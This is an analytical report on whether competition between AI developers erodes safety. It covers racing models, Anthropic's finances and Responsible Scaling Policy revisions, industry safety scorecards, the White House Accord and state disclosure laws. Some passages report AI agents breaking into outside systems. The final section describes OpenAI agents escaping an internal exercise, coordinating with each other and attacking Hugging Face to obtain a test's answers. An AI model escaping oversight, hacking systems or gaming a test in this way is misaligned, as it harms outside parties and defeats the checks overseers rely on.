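The two-company game allows only two levels of care. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, let teams choose any level and asked what makes a race more dangerous. Their model has five quantities:

- *n* is the number of teams.
- *c* is a team's capability, drawn at random between 0 and µ.
- *s* is the level of safety a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety).
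- *e* is enmity, or how much a team minds losing. At 0 it does not care who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.
- µ measures how much capability matters compared with corner-cutting. When µ is high, skipping precautions gains a team very little.

Each team's score is *c* − *s*, where *s* is its level of precaution, so precautions slow the team down. The team with the highest score wins, and its system works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e* and a disaster at 0.

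In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that reduces its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning is worth *se* more to it than a rival's win, so the cut raises its expected payoff by ε*se*/µ. But the cut also makes its own system less likely to work, and because the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, this lowers its expected payoff by ε/*n*. The gain and loss are equal when *s* = µ/(*en*). If µ/(*en*) is greater than 1, every team takes full precautions.

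Armstrong and colleagues solved two more cases. When each team knows only its own capability, the weakest teams take the most risk because they are furthest behind. When everyone knows everyone's capability, the strongest team wins, and it sets its safety level to its lead over the runner-up divided by *e*. It can therefore be fully safe if its lead is large, but must cut precautions if the race is close. With µ at 1, their formulas give the following chances of disaster.

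| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Enmity between teams always raises the risk, and adding teams usually does too. The exception is when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. With µ (the importance of capability) at 6 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from about 2 per cent to 0.5 per cent, because only weak teams skimp on safety and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

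Surprisingly, the risk is lowest in every row of the table when teams know neither their own strength nor anyone else's, because a team that knows its strength can tell when a gamble is worth taking. Knowing everyone's strength can be safer or more dangerous than knowing only one's own, depending on the other quantities. It is safer for the two milder teams in the table, but if µ is 2 and two teams are fully hostile, it raises the risk from 33 to 42 per cent.

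The percentages are not forecasts, because nobody has measured µ or *e* for real companies, and the model assumes a single race with one winner, in which every precaution slows a team down. It also sets the value of a disaster at 0, so a fully hostile team considers extinction no worse than losing. People who dread a disaster would give it a negative value. With five fully hostile teams, µ at 1 and no information, the safety level rises from 0.2 to 0.4 if every team values a disaster at −1. At −4, every team takes full precautions. In this model, staff who see the risk can therefore make a large difference, provided that the people who set the safety level share their view.

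### A supply chain for ordinary accidents

Many AI accidents are small, and the company using the model bears the losses. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Nikita Tsoy, 2026) studies this case and finds that competition can push some companies to spend more on safety. In its example, several competing travel agencies use a chatbot built on one provider's model. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers.

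The provider moves first, collecting data and using it to train the model to avoid such mistakes. It then bargains with each agency over a fee, each agency adds safety training of its own, and they compete for customers. An agency's cost per sale is

*a* + *b*/(*k* + *n*^ρ)^β

where *a* is the cost with a perfectly trained model, *b* is the size of the accident costs that training can reduce, *k* is the agency's own safety data and *n* is the provider's. The exponent ρ is below 1 because general data suits an agency's customers less well than its own data does, and β determines how quickly accidents fall as data grows.

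Fewer accidents lower an agency's costs, which lets it take customers from its rivals. The industry gains less than the agency does, because those customers only move from one agency to another. With five agencies selling moderately similar services (0.5 on the model's scale from 0 to 1), an agency gains 2.3 times as much from lowering its own costs as the industry does. If β is 1 and the provider's data is the same in both cases, each agency ends up with about 1.5 times the total safety data that would maximise the industry's profit.

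The firms' investment in safety may still be too little for everyone else. In the same example, they invest slightly less than would be best for companies and consumers together, and this measure does not count harm to consumers from accidents. Stronger competition can also lower total investment, because it leaves firms with less profit to protect.

The provider's safety work benefits every agency, but the provider can recover only part of that benefit through fees. Suppose it charges a flat subscription, has half the bargaining power, and ρ is one half. If the agencies also do their own safety training, the provider collects only a quarter of the data that would be best for the industry. The agencies would gladly pay together for the provider to do more, but each negotiates alone. If the provider does so much that the agencies do no safety training, and they compete fiercely, it can do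 more than is best for the industry.

A frontier developer is in the provider's position, so the encouraging half of Tsoy's result mostly applies to its customers. The main model also has only one provider, so it doesn't cover the competition between several that Armstrong and colleagues had in mind. It explicitly leaves out catastrophic risk too. Companies can learn from thousands of small chatbot errors, and customers can punish them for each one, but a one-time accident that kills the customers leaves no chance for either.

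### Contracts, customers and release dates

In all of these models, a company is a single decision-maker with fixed preferences. A real company has also signed contracts that affect what it can afford to do. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) describes a mismatch between the company's costs and its income. Anthropic has promised at least $475 billion to cloud providers, and must pay much of it however little its customers use. About 80 per cent of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from business customers who pay by use, and many customers can cut back or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic told investors it must "expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments.

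An amended filing in November added third-quarter results. The figures come from *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026).

| Anthropic in 2026 | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.6bn | $17.0bn |
| Growth on the previous quarter | about 144% | about 47% |
| Operating expenses | $10.6bn | $17.5bn |
| Operating profit or loss | $974m profit | $567m loss |

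Commitments had reached $895.4 billion, mostly for computing and infrastructure. That is about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. Price cuts and discounts had also reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters.

Committing to less computing capacity would also be expensive. Anthropic blamed its operating loss mainly on capacity bought at short notice, which costs much more than capacity under its long contracts. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* that the company had underestimated its needs before, and that missing some payments could put it in default on other agreements. A company in this position has to predict demand years ahead and then make sure demand reaches that level.

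Companies are under pressure to release quickly because a customer who pays by use can switch to a rival's better model within days. Mowshowitz attributes the slower third quarter partly to a period when Anthropic's models compared poorly with OpenAI's. If revenue had stayed flat that quarter, Anthropic would have taken in $5.4 billion less. Few safety delays would cost that much, but a manager who asks for another month of testing has to justify it against numbers of this size, and the benefit, an avoided accident, will not appear in any quarter's results.

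Safeguards can also drive away customers after release. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) compares two launches from September. OpenAI warned that the safeguards on its Astra model might slow or stop legitimate work. Anthropic advertised 85 per cent fewer interventions on medical and biology questions, and about 60 per cent fewer cybersecurity interventions per session for some users. Fewer interventions don't necessarily mean less safety, since a more accurate filter also interrupts less. But customers notice every interruption and rarely notice when a filter misses something, so a looser filter appeals to them in much the same way as a more accurate one.

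Anthropic's managers have more freedom than most. The company had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, and was profitable excluding stock-based pay and charges for an employee donation scheme. Its legal form also protects it from shareholders who want faster growth. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' financial interests with its stated mission and the interests of people its conduct affects. A trust with no financial stake can choose most of the board, and the founders will hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on most other matters. These arrangements do not protect the company from pressure by customers or suppliers, though, and Mowshowitz doubts that the trust is equipped to act as a safety body.

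Anthropic told investors in a filing that its models' capabilities might "advance more rapidly" than its ability to build and check safety measures. Companies list even unlikely risks in such filings, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the statement is weak evidence that Anthropic expects its safety work to fall behind. But it shows that the people who signed the filing had considered the possibility.

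### The case that competition rewards safety

Customers can also give a company a reason to invest in safety. Businesses do not want a model that leaks their data or deletes their files, and they will pay more for one they can trust. In Tsoy's analysis, the provider earns higher fees for a safer model even though it bears none of the accident costs. In the two-company game, a company would do better to be careful if rushing made it lose more than 2 in business.

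Concern for its reputation also gives a company a reason to prevent harms that its customers do not suffer directly, but other companies' incidents can damage that reputation too. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, quotes a warning that a serious incident involving any company's frontier AI could affect Anthropic. Developers therefore have some reason to want their rivals to be careful. But each company's own care protects its reputation less than it would if the public judged every company separately, so some of the incentive to underinvest in safety remains.

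A reputation for caution can also cost a company business. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, reports that Anthropic told investors its views on safety could make it a political target. Nolan describes a similar case that had already occurred. Anthropic refused to allow some military and surveillance uses of its models, and in February President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using them. The Pentagon later labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and an appeals court panel upheld the label in September. The dispute was about how a customer could use the models, so it is weak evidence about testing before release. It does show a company keeping to a principle at the expense of its business, which a simple model of profit-seeking would not predict.

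The fullest argument for optimism is the "Race to the Top" described in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). A company that adopts a responsible practice attracts people who care about it. Amodei asks recruits who accept an offer for this reason to say so to the companies they turned down, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few candidates do this. Customers and journalists sometimes have the same effect. Rivals can also copy safety methods that a company publishes, and the public can judge risks better when a company reports its own.

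This could work even on a rival that does not care about safety, because skilled researchers are scarce and every company wants them. In the two-company game, losing them makes rushing less profitable. But Amodei runs one of the competitors, and he does not name a practice or say how many companies changed. The method also works best for practices that an outsider can recognise. A candidate can ask whether a company publishes its safety framework, but will struggle to learn whether managers cut last month's tests from six weeks to two.

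Amodei concedes that the race to the bottom is "very real". He also accepts that the Race to the Top works better for the leading company, and that leading speeds up the whole field. That is a serious drawback by the argument's own standards, since the improvement in rivals' conduct would have to outweigh the loss of time to prepare. He believes that Anthropic's record supports the strategy, but judging it would require knowing how quickly and carefully its rivals would have moved if the company had never existed.

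### What decides between the models

The models reach different conclusions mainly because they are based on different assumptions about who bears the harm. In Tsoy's model, accidents harm companies that can prevent them, while in Krueger's example they harm everyone. Each assumption is probably right for some accidents. An airline whose chatbot invents a refund policy pays for the mistake, but the break-ins during Anthropic's tests harmed outsiders. On this evidence, competition is a reasonable safeguard against errors that customers can see, but a poor one against rare, very large harms to other people.

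Safety measures also slow companies down, and Krueger expects some of that delay to last. Keeping people involved in decisions is slow because an organisation may take weeks to discuss a result that an AI system could act on in milliseconds. But if the reductions in interventions that Anthropic advertised came from more accurate filters, engineering can reduce other drawbacks of safety measures, and each reduction makes it easier for a company to be careful, whatever its rivals do.

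The evidence is mixed on whether the competition between AI companies will have a single winner. Falling prices and customers who switch back and forth suggest that several companies will share the market for years, and repeated dealings can then keep them careful about safety. Anthropic's statement that it will lose without automated research, as Mowshowitz reads it, suggests that its leaders expect something closer to a race with one winner. That belief affects how much they spend on safety even if it is wrong.

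More information can make a race safer or more dangerous, depending on what it is about. Armstrong and colleagues found that a race becomes more dangerous when teams know more about their own or their rivals' capability. In the repeated game, companies need to know how careful their rivals have been. At present they learn much more about rivals' capability than about how careful they are, because developers have good reason to advertise a strong model but little reason to disclose that they shortened a test.

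Neither Armstrong and colleagues nor Tsoy fitted their models to data on how AI companies behave. A direct test would compare one company's safety spending and testing time before and after a rival released a stronger model. If both fell while the staff's estimate of the danger stayed the same, competition would be the likely cause.

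## Do voluntary safety commitments hold under competition?

In some versions of the two-company game, a company will be careful if it trusts its rival to be careful too. Voluntary commitments, public promises that no law enforces, are one way to build that trust. They are easy to make, but a company can withdraw one when it becomes hard to keep.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy provides the longest record of what happens to a voluntary safety commitment under competition. The company published it in September 2023, before any other developer had a similar safety framework, and had issued eight versions by May 2026.

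### The original promise

The policy consisted of if-then commitments, each a promise to apply a specified safeguard, or to stop, once a model reached a specified capability. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, for example, Anthropic would have to add stricter protections against misuse and against theft of the model's weights. The company grouped these protections into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). It described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined because it did not yet know what much stronger models would require.

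Anthropic promised to pause if a model was about to reach a new level before the safeguards were ready. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, point to a footnote that qualified this promise. At first the exception covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer bringing the world close to catastrophe. The second version, in October 2024, widened it to let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then also argue for regulation to the US government. The pause therefore depended on what rivals did, although many readers took it to be binding.

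### Four mechanisms and their results

When Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, it listed four ways it had expected the original to reduce risk and assessed how they had worked out (Anthropic, 2026).

| Mechanism | What Anthropic hoped for | Its assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Internal pressure | Staff would treat safeguards as a condition of training and launching models | Worked |
| Race to the top | Rivals would adopt similar policies, which might become industry standards or inform laws | Worked |
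| Consensus about risk | Evidence that a model had crossed a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act | Mostly failed |
| Help from governments | By the time safeguards became too demanding for one company, governments would help to coordinate them | Has not happened so far |

The best evidence for internal pressure is that Anthropic developed classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers for dangerous material, to meet the ASL-3 standard. Anthropic first applied the standard in May 2025, and it found the cost of the classifiers reasonable.

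OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first policy, and Williams and Freund count eleven companies that have done so. Some of the ideas later appeared in laws. Anthropic was not solely responsible for this, since governments were also asking companies for such frameworks. Companies that adopt a framework also may not follow it.

The third mechanism failed because of what Anthropic calls a "zone of ambiguity". The company had expected to be able to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, but its models came close to some thresholds and the tests could not show whether they had crossed them. In biology, the models passed most of the tests that Anthropic could run quickly, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But passing those tests did not show that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive,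 and by the time such a trial ends, stronger models are already available.

Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards anyway in these cases. An uncertain threshold can be good enough to trigger a manageable precaution, because a company can choose to err on the side of caution. It is much less useful for persuading a rival or a government to accept burdens, since they can cite the same uncertainty as a reason to wait.

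Thresholds also gave the company a reason not to examine its models too closely. If declaring that a model had crossed one would trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause, managers would benefit from concluding that it hadn't. Williams and Freund list this perverse incentive among Anthropic's reasons for the rewrite. A decision from the same month shows how much room there was for judgement. On 10 February, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. Crossing that threshold would have required the company to make a formal case that it had reduced the risks. According to Anthropic's revision log (2026), ruling out that a model had crossed it was becoming harder and relied on more subjective assessments than the company would have liked. Anthropic published a report on the model's sabotage risks anyway, and two weeks later the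 new policy removed the threshold.

### Early adjustments

The log also records four shortfalls from the policy's first year. One round of tests finished three days after its three-month deadline. Staff replaced some placeholder tests of autonomy without updating the policy. Some tests omitted basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, such as prompting it to reason step by step. The tests in one area were not designed to leave the required margin for a sixfold increase in scale.

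Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, which seems plausible, and it deserves some credit for publishing them. But in three of the four cases it responded in part by changing the policy's text. For instance, it extended the three-month interval to six months, arguing that rushing makes tests worse.

Anthropic made another change in May 2025, the month ASL-3 safeguards first took effect. The security standard already excluded threats from highly sophisticated insiders working under the influence of a state. Version 2.2 extended the exemption to all sophisticated insiders and to any staff member compromised by a state. Anthropic called this a minor revision, but it made the standard easier to meet just as the company had to start meeting it.

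### What version 3.0 dropped, kept and added

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separated what Anthropic would do regardless of what its rivals did from what it thought the whole industry should do, and several former commitments became recommendations.

| Subject | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Implied a pause if safeguards could not keep risk acceptable | No such promise |
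| Chemical and biological weapons | ASL-3 protections at the relevant threshold | Kept, whatever rivals do |
| Protecting weights from state-level hackers | Required at a higher capability level | Recommended for the whole industry |
| Future safeguards | Specified two capability levels ahead | Specified one level ahead |
| Automated AI research | Formal safety case once a model could replace an entry-level researcher | One higher threshold, with no promise of a formal case |
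| Nuclear and radiological risks | Included | Removed |
| Sabotage by a model with access to sensitive systems | Not a category | Added |
| Safety goals | No public roadmap | A "Frontier Safety Roadmap" of non-binding goals |
| Overall risk | No regular report | A "Risk Report" every three to six months |

Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, so the rewrite weakened only promises about the future. It also kept an officer responsible for compliance, an anonymous channel for staff to report violations, and an annual outside review of whether it had followed its main procedures.

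The policy no longer mentions cyber operations, which earlier versions had listed as a capability under assessment but never as a formal risk category. Anthropic made this change before it discovered the January break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

Risk Reports cover more than system cards do, including some models that Anthropic uses only internally and the company's reasons for going ahead. If the decision to go ahead depends partly on how little risk Anthropic adds to what others are already creating, the board and the company's trust must approve the report. An outsider has to review it only if the model can automate or greatly speed up the work of top research teams and Anthropic has heavily redacted the report.

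The new policy also makes a less visible change to who moves first. Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards and could weaken them if rivals failed to match them. It now starts with weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. In the repeated two-company game, the old rule can keep both companies careful, but if both adopt the new one, each may wait for the other indefinitely. Anthropic has also promised to make a significant effort to match any rival's more effective safeguards at comparable cost, but this helps only once some company has gone first.

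Anthropic made three smaller revisions by the end of May. Version 3.1 clarified the threshold for automated research and stated that Anthropic remained free to pause. Version 3.2 let the company's trust request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers, which partly makes up for the narrow conditions in version 3.0. Version 3.3 revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons.

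### The charge of a broken promise

Critics complained that Anthropic had made the pause sound more binding than it was and had failed to correct people who took it literally. They also saw little reason to trust the new promises. The exception in the footnote is only a partial defence, because a company that benefits from a reputation for restraint should expect people to rely on its main statement.

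Williams and Freund were also negative at first, particularly about losing the promise to pause, but became more positive after studying the new version. They argue that Anthropic had three options. It could have paused when its safeguards fell short, which it believed would have left it behind and unable to do useful safety research. It could have kept the promise and used the exception to avoid pausing, which would have given it a reason to understate the risk it was adding. Or it could have dropped the promise and explained why, which is what it did. They prefer the third option because they think honesty about constraints is better than a commitment the company would not follow.

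This is a good argument for replacing a promise that the company expects to break. It does not excuse letting people believe the promise was firm, and it leaves out the promise's effects while it was in force. Williams and Freund concede that an actual pause would have been a credible signal of danger and might have prompted governments to act. A company is unlikely to have the same effect by reporting that the risk is unacceptable and defending the model's release anyway. Williams and Freund are less troubled by this than they might be because they never thought a pause was likely. If well-informed rivals also thought a pause was unlikely, the promise can't have done much to make them more careful.

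They still worry that other companies will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own policies without adding anything in return. They point out that Anthropic still largely sets its own goals and judges its own progress. It could have promised minimum staffing for its safety goals, or board approval before releasing very capable models, without much burden. They also argue that if the problem is collective action, the company should, by its own logic, push harder for regulation.

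### How other companies have done

Anthropic is an unusual company, so its record may not be typical. Two earlier sets of promises covered more of the industry. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, made commitments to the Biden White House that included testing models before release and protecting model weights. More companies joined later. A 2025 study, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored the signatories on what they had disclosed. Scores varied widely and were especially low for protecting weights. A company may have good security without disclosing it, so a low score does not necessarily mean that its weights are poorly protected. But a promise that outsiders cannot check does little to reassure rivals, even if the company is keeping it.

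At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also promised, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below their chosen thresholds. Williams and Freund counted twelve companies, including Anthropic, that had a framework a year after the deadline. At least four of the sixteen had therefore not published one, and the number may be higher because the twelve may include companies that did not sign.

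That part of the pledge has fared worse. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) cites a review that concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause development. All four had signed the pledge in Seoul, counting DeepMind as part of Google. It is unclear whether the other three were following Anthropic or responding separately to the same pressures.

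The review was part of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a regular scorecard from a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. Krishan (2026) reports in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* that seven independent experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using the American scale from F (0) to A+ (4.3). The table gives the overall results and the grades in three of the areas.

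| Company | Score | Grade, July 2026 | Grade, winter 2025 | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B- | D+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C+ | D+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | C | D | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D | C- | F | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D | D- | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- | D- | F | D |
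| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | not graded | F | F | D- |

Of the eight companies graded both times, four received a lower grade the second time and only Meta received a higher one. The three leaders did best at sharing information. All nine companies received their lowest or joint-lowest grade for existential safety, which covers preparation for systems that could threaten human survival. Companies appear more willing to describe their precautions than to take the most demanding ones.

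These grades do not directly measure whether companies keep their promises. The four companies that weakened their pause commitments also rank in the top four, partly because the index grades many other things and companies that never promised to pause had no commitment to weaken. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) adds that the scores do not certify how safely any particular model performs. The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which covers only disclosure, found that companies were less open on average than the year before. Good grades for sharing information therefore show that the leaders do better than their competitors, but not necessarily that they are becoming more open.

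The reviewers also noted that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all had bans on military work, which the industry has since abandoned or narrowed. These rules were clearer than any capability threshold, but they were still weakened once a large customer wanted something different. Anthropic has refused certain military uses and lost government business as a result, which shows that a company can still hold to part of such a rule.

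### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The newest set of promises came after companies' models had repeatedly broken into outside systems. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the administration's preferred term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which is part of SpaceX.

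The Accord sets out four layers of control but originally gave no dates. The companies agreed on some dates at a meeting with officials on 3 December, described in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

| Layer | Purpose | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment, and prevent them from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways | Announce a plan by 31 December 2026 and have minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
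| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems | Form by 31 December 2026 |
| Outside auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire by 31 December 2026, with no date for finishing an audit |
| Independent board committee | Receive the reports and see that problems are fixed | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and said companies should police themselves. It creates no new legal duties, though it mentions possible future laws. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, notes that companies face no penalty for missing a deadline. Even those at the signing disagreed about the agreement's value. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks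 said the companies were now accepting responsibility for safety.

The government has at least kept up some pressure. On 4 October, Trump announced a task force led by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). At its first meeting, the task force commissioned a report on the risks and asked one of its members to set up a way to report incidents (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*). It also warned developers that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

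By early December the companies had agreed to a timetable, but none of the deadlines had arrived, so it was too soon to judge compliance. Some commitments are also worded more weakly than others. The companies promised to hire an auditor, but The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying only that they "will aim" to have the board committees meet.

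The Accord could go further than Anthropic's policy on outside checks, because it applies to all six companies and its audits do not depend on a model being very capable or a report being heavily redacted. How much the audits add will depend on who does them. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the Accord does not define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire the firm that helped design its controls, or keep its riskiest systems out of the audit, and still claim to have complied. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and would gain from stricter rules, but the Accord does leave these questions open.

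None of the Accord's layers contains an if-then commitment, which would specify a capability at which a company must delay or stop. The Accord therefore does not replace the promises that the four leading companies have weakened. It also does not cover Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek or Mistral, so a signatory that worries about losing to them has the same excuse as before for weakening its commitments.

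### Which promises companies keep

Companies have mostly kept promises they could sustain on their own. Anthropic kept its ASL-3 protections, which it had already built, but dropped its commitment to stronger security against states. It cited RAND, an American research organisation, which had concluded that the highest standard of security was not currently possible and would probably need government help. Competition is part of the explanation, as the company says, but it also blames inconclusive tests and a political climate hostile to regulation, and it is not clear from its account how much each contributed.

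It also helps if anyone can tell whether a promise has been kept. Anyone can see whether a company has published a Risk Report, but the company can argue for months over whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic met two of its Roadmap goals within six weeks, launching some ambitious security projects and completing an internal report. Both goals were easy to verify, but also easy to achieve. We can't tell from the record so far which of these matters more for keeping a promise, because few companies have made one that was clear and also required a large sacrifice. The bans on military use come closest, and companies dropped or weakened most of them.

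Anthropic's main retreat from its commitments was to rewrite its policy before the strictest requirements took effect. It never announced that a model had become too dangerous and then released it anyway. Checking companies only against their current policies will miss this kind of retreat, so a scorecard has to compare each version of a policy with the one before.

There is less evidence on whether it matters who judges compliance. In most of these cases the company interpreted its own promise and could also amend it. The trust's new power over outside reviews is a modest exception, and the Accord's auditors could be a larger one. All six companies will probably hire an auditor on time, since doing so is cheap and visible, but the commitment will be harder to keep if an auditor finds a serious fault a week before a launch.

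## Which rules could change the incentives, and who would check compliance?

A company that finds a serious fault a week before a launch has to weigh the consequences of a delay against those of going ahead. If only its own promise requires it to delay, going ahead brings some embarrassment. A law can add a fine, a lawsuit or a ban on selling the model, and it can put rivals under the same duty. Whether the law changes the company's decision depends on how large the penalty is and how likely anyone is to discover the breach.

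### The arithmetic of deterrence

In the two-company game, each company gained 2 by rushing, whatever the other did. If a regulator catches every company that rushes, a fine of 2 cancels the gain. If it catches only one in four, the same fine costs a company 0.5 on average, so the company still gains 1.5 by rushing. A fine deters only when its size times the chance of detection is at least 2.

| Chance of detection | Smallest fine that cancels a gain of 2 |
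|---|---|
| Certain | 2 |
| 1 in 2 | 4 |
| 1 in 4 | 8 |
| 1 in 10 | 20 |
| 1 in 50 | 100 |

Better inspection can therefore replace bigger fines. A regulator that raises its chance of catching a violation from one in ten to one in four can cut the fine from 20 to 8 and deter just as well. This calculation assumes that the law punishes rushing, which the laws American states have passed so far do not do.

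### What the disclosure laws require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than a set amount of computation, and its heavier duties fall only on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Such a developer must publish and follow a safety framework that explains, among other things, how it sets capability thresholds, uses outside assessors and protects model weights. It must summarise its risk assessments when it releases a model. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, it must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property, in a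 single incident.

Disclosure turns a voluntary framework into a legal duty, so a company that breaks its own rules risks a penalty. It also lets rivals see how careful the company claims to be, which they need to know for repeated competition to keep them all careful. A company that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and justify the change within 30 days.

But the company still writes the framework. *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill, notes that the bill sets no particular standards for what companies disclose. A company can therefore reduce its legal exposure by promising less. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause almost two months after SB 53 took effect, and nothing in the law prevents a company from doing so.

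*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. Anthropic's experience with its own thresholds supports that view, since tests that seemed adequate in 2023 gave few clear answers by 2026. But the pace of change is a better argument against fixed technical standards than against requiring developers to let someone check their compliance.

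The penalties under SB 53 are small for a large AI company. O'Melveny, a law firm, gives the maximum as $1 million per violation, which the state attorney general has to pursue. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in that much about every eight minutes. If a company stood to gain $100 million by launching early, and the state had a one-in-four chance of catching it, the fine would have to be $400 million to cancel out the gain on average. The attorney general could allege several violations at once, though, and the company might lose customers if it were found in violation.

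New York and Illinois have followed California's model. The comparison below draws mainly on *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), an analysis by another law firm, Davis Wright Tremaine.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act, as amended) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 |
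| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1m per violation | $1m, then $3m for later violations | $1m, then $3m for later violations |
| Outside audits | None | None | Every year |
| Whistleblower protection | Some employees | None | Wider than California's |

*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that a consensus is emerging on requiring companies to adopt and publish safety frameworks, even though the federal government has opposed state regulation.

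The European Union's AI Act goes further, because it imposes safety duties directly on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to meet them. Signatories write a safety framework, assess risks before release and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. Signing is voluntary, but Meta, which refused to sign, is still bound by the Act's duties. The Act allows fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and set August 2026 as the date from which the European Commission could impose them. A company that earned revenue at Anthropic's third-quarter rate for a full year could face a fine of about $2 billion. If the chance of detection were one in four, the expected fine would be about $500 million, which is large enough to affect a decision about a launch.

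### A hack that nobody had to report

SB 53 had its first serious test in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped an internal exercise and attacked Hugging Face to get the answers to a cybersecurity test. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, about 1,200 agents found a message board where they could swap information, and 700 joined the attack. At a hearing on 10 August, a deputy director of the Office of Emergency Services said the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report to the state.

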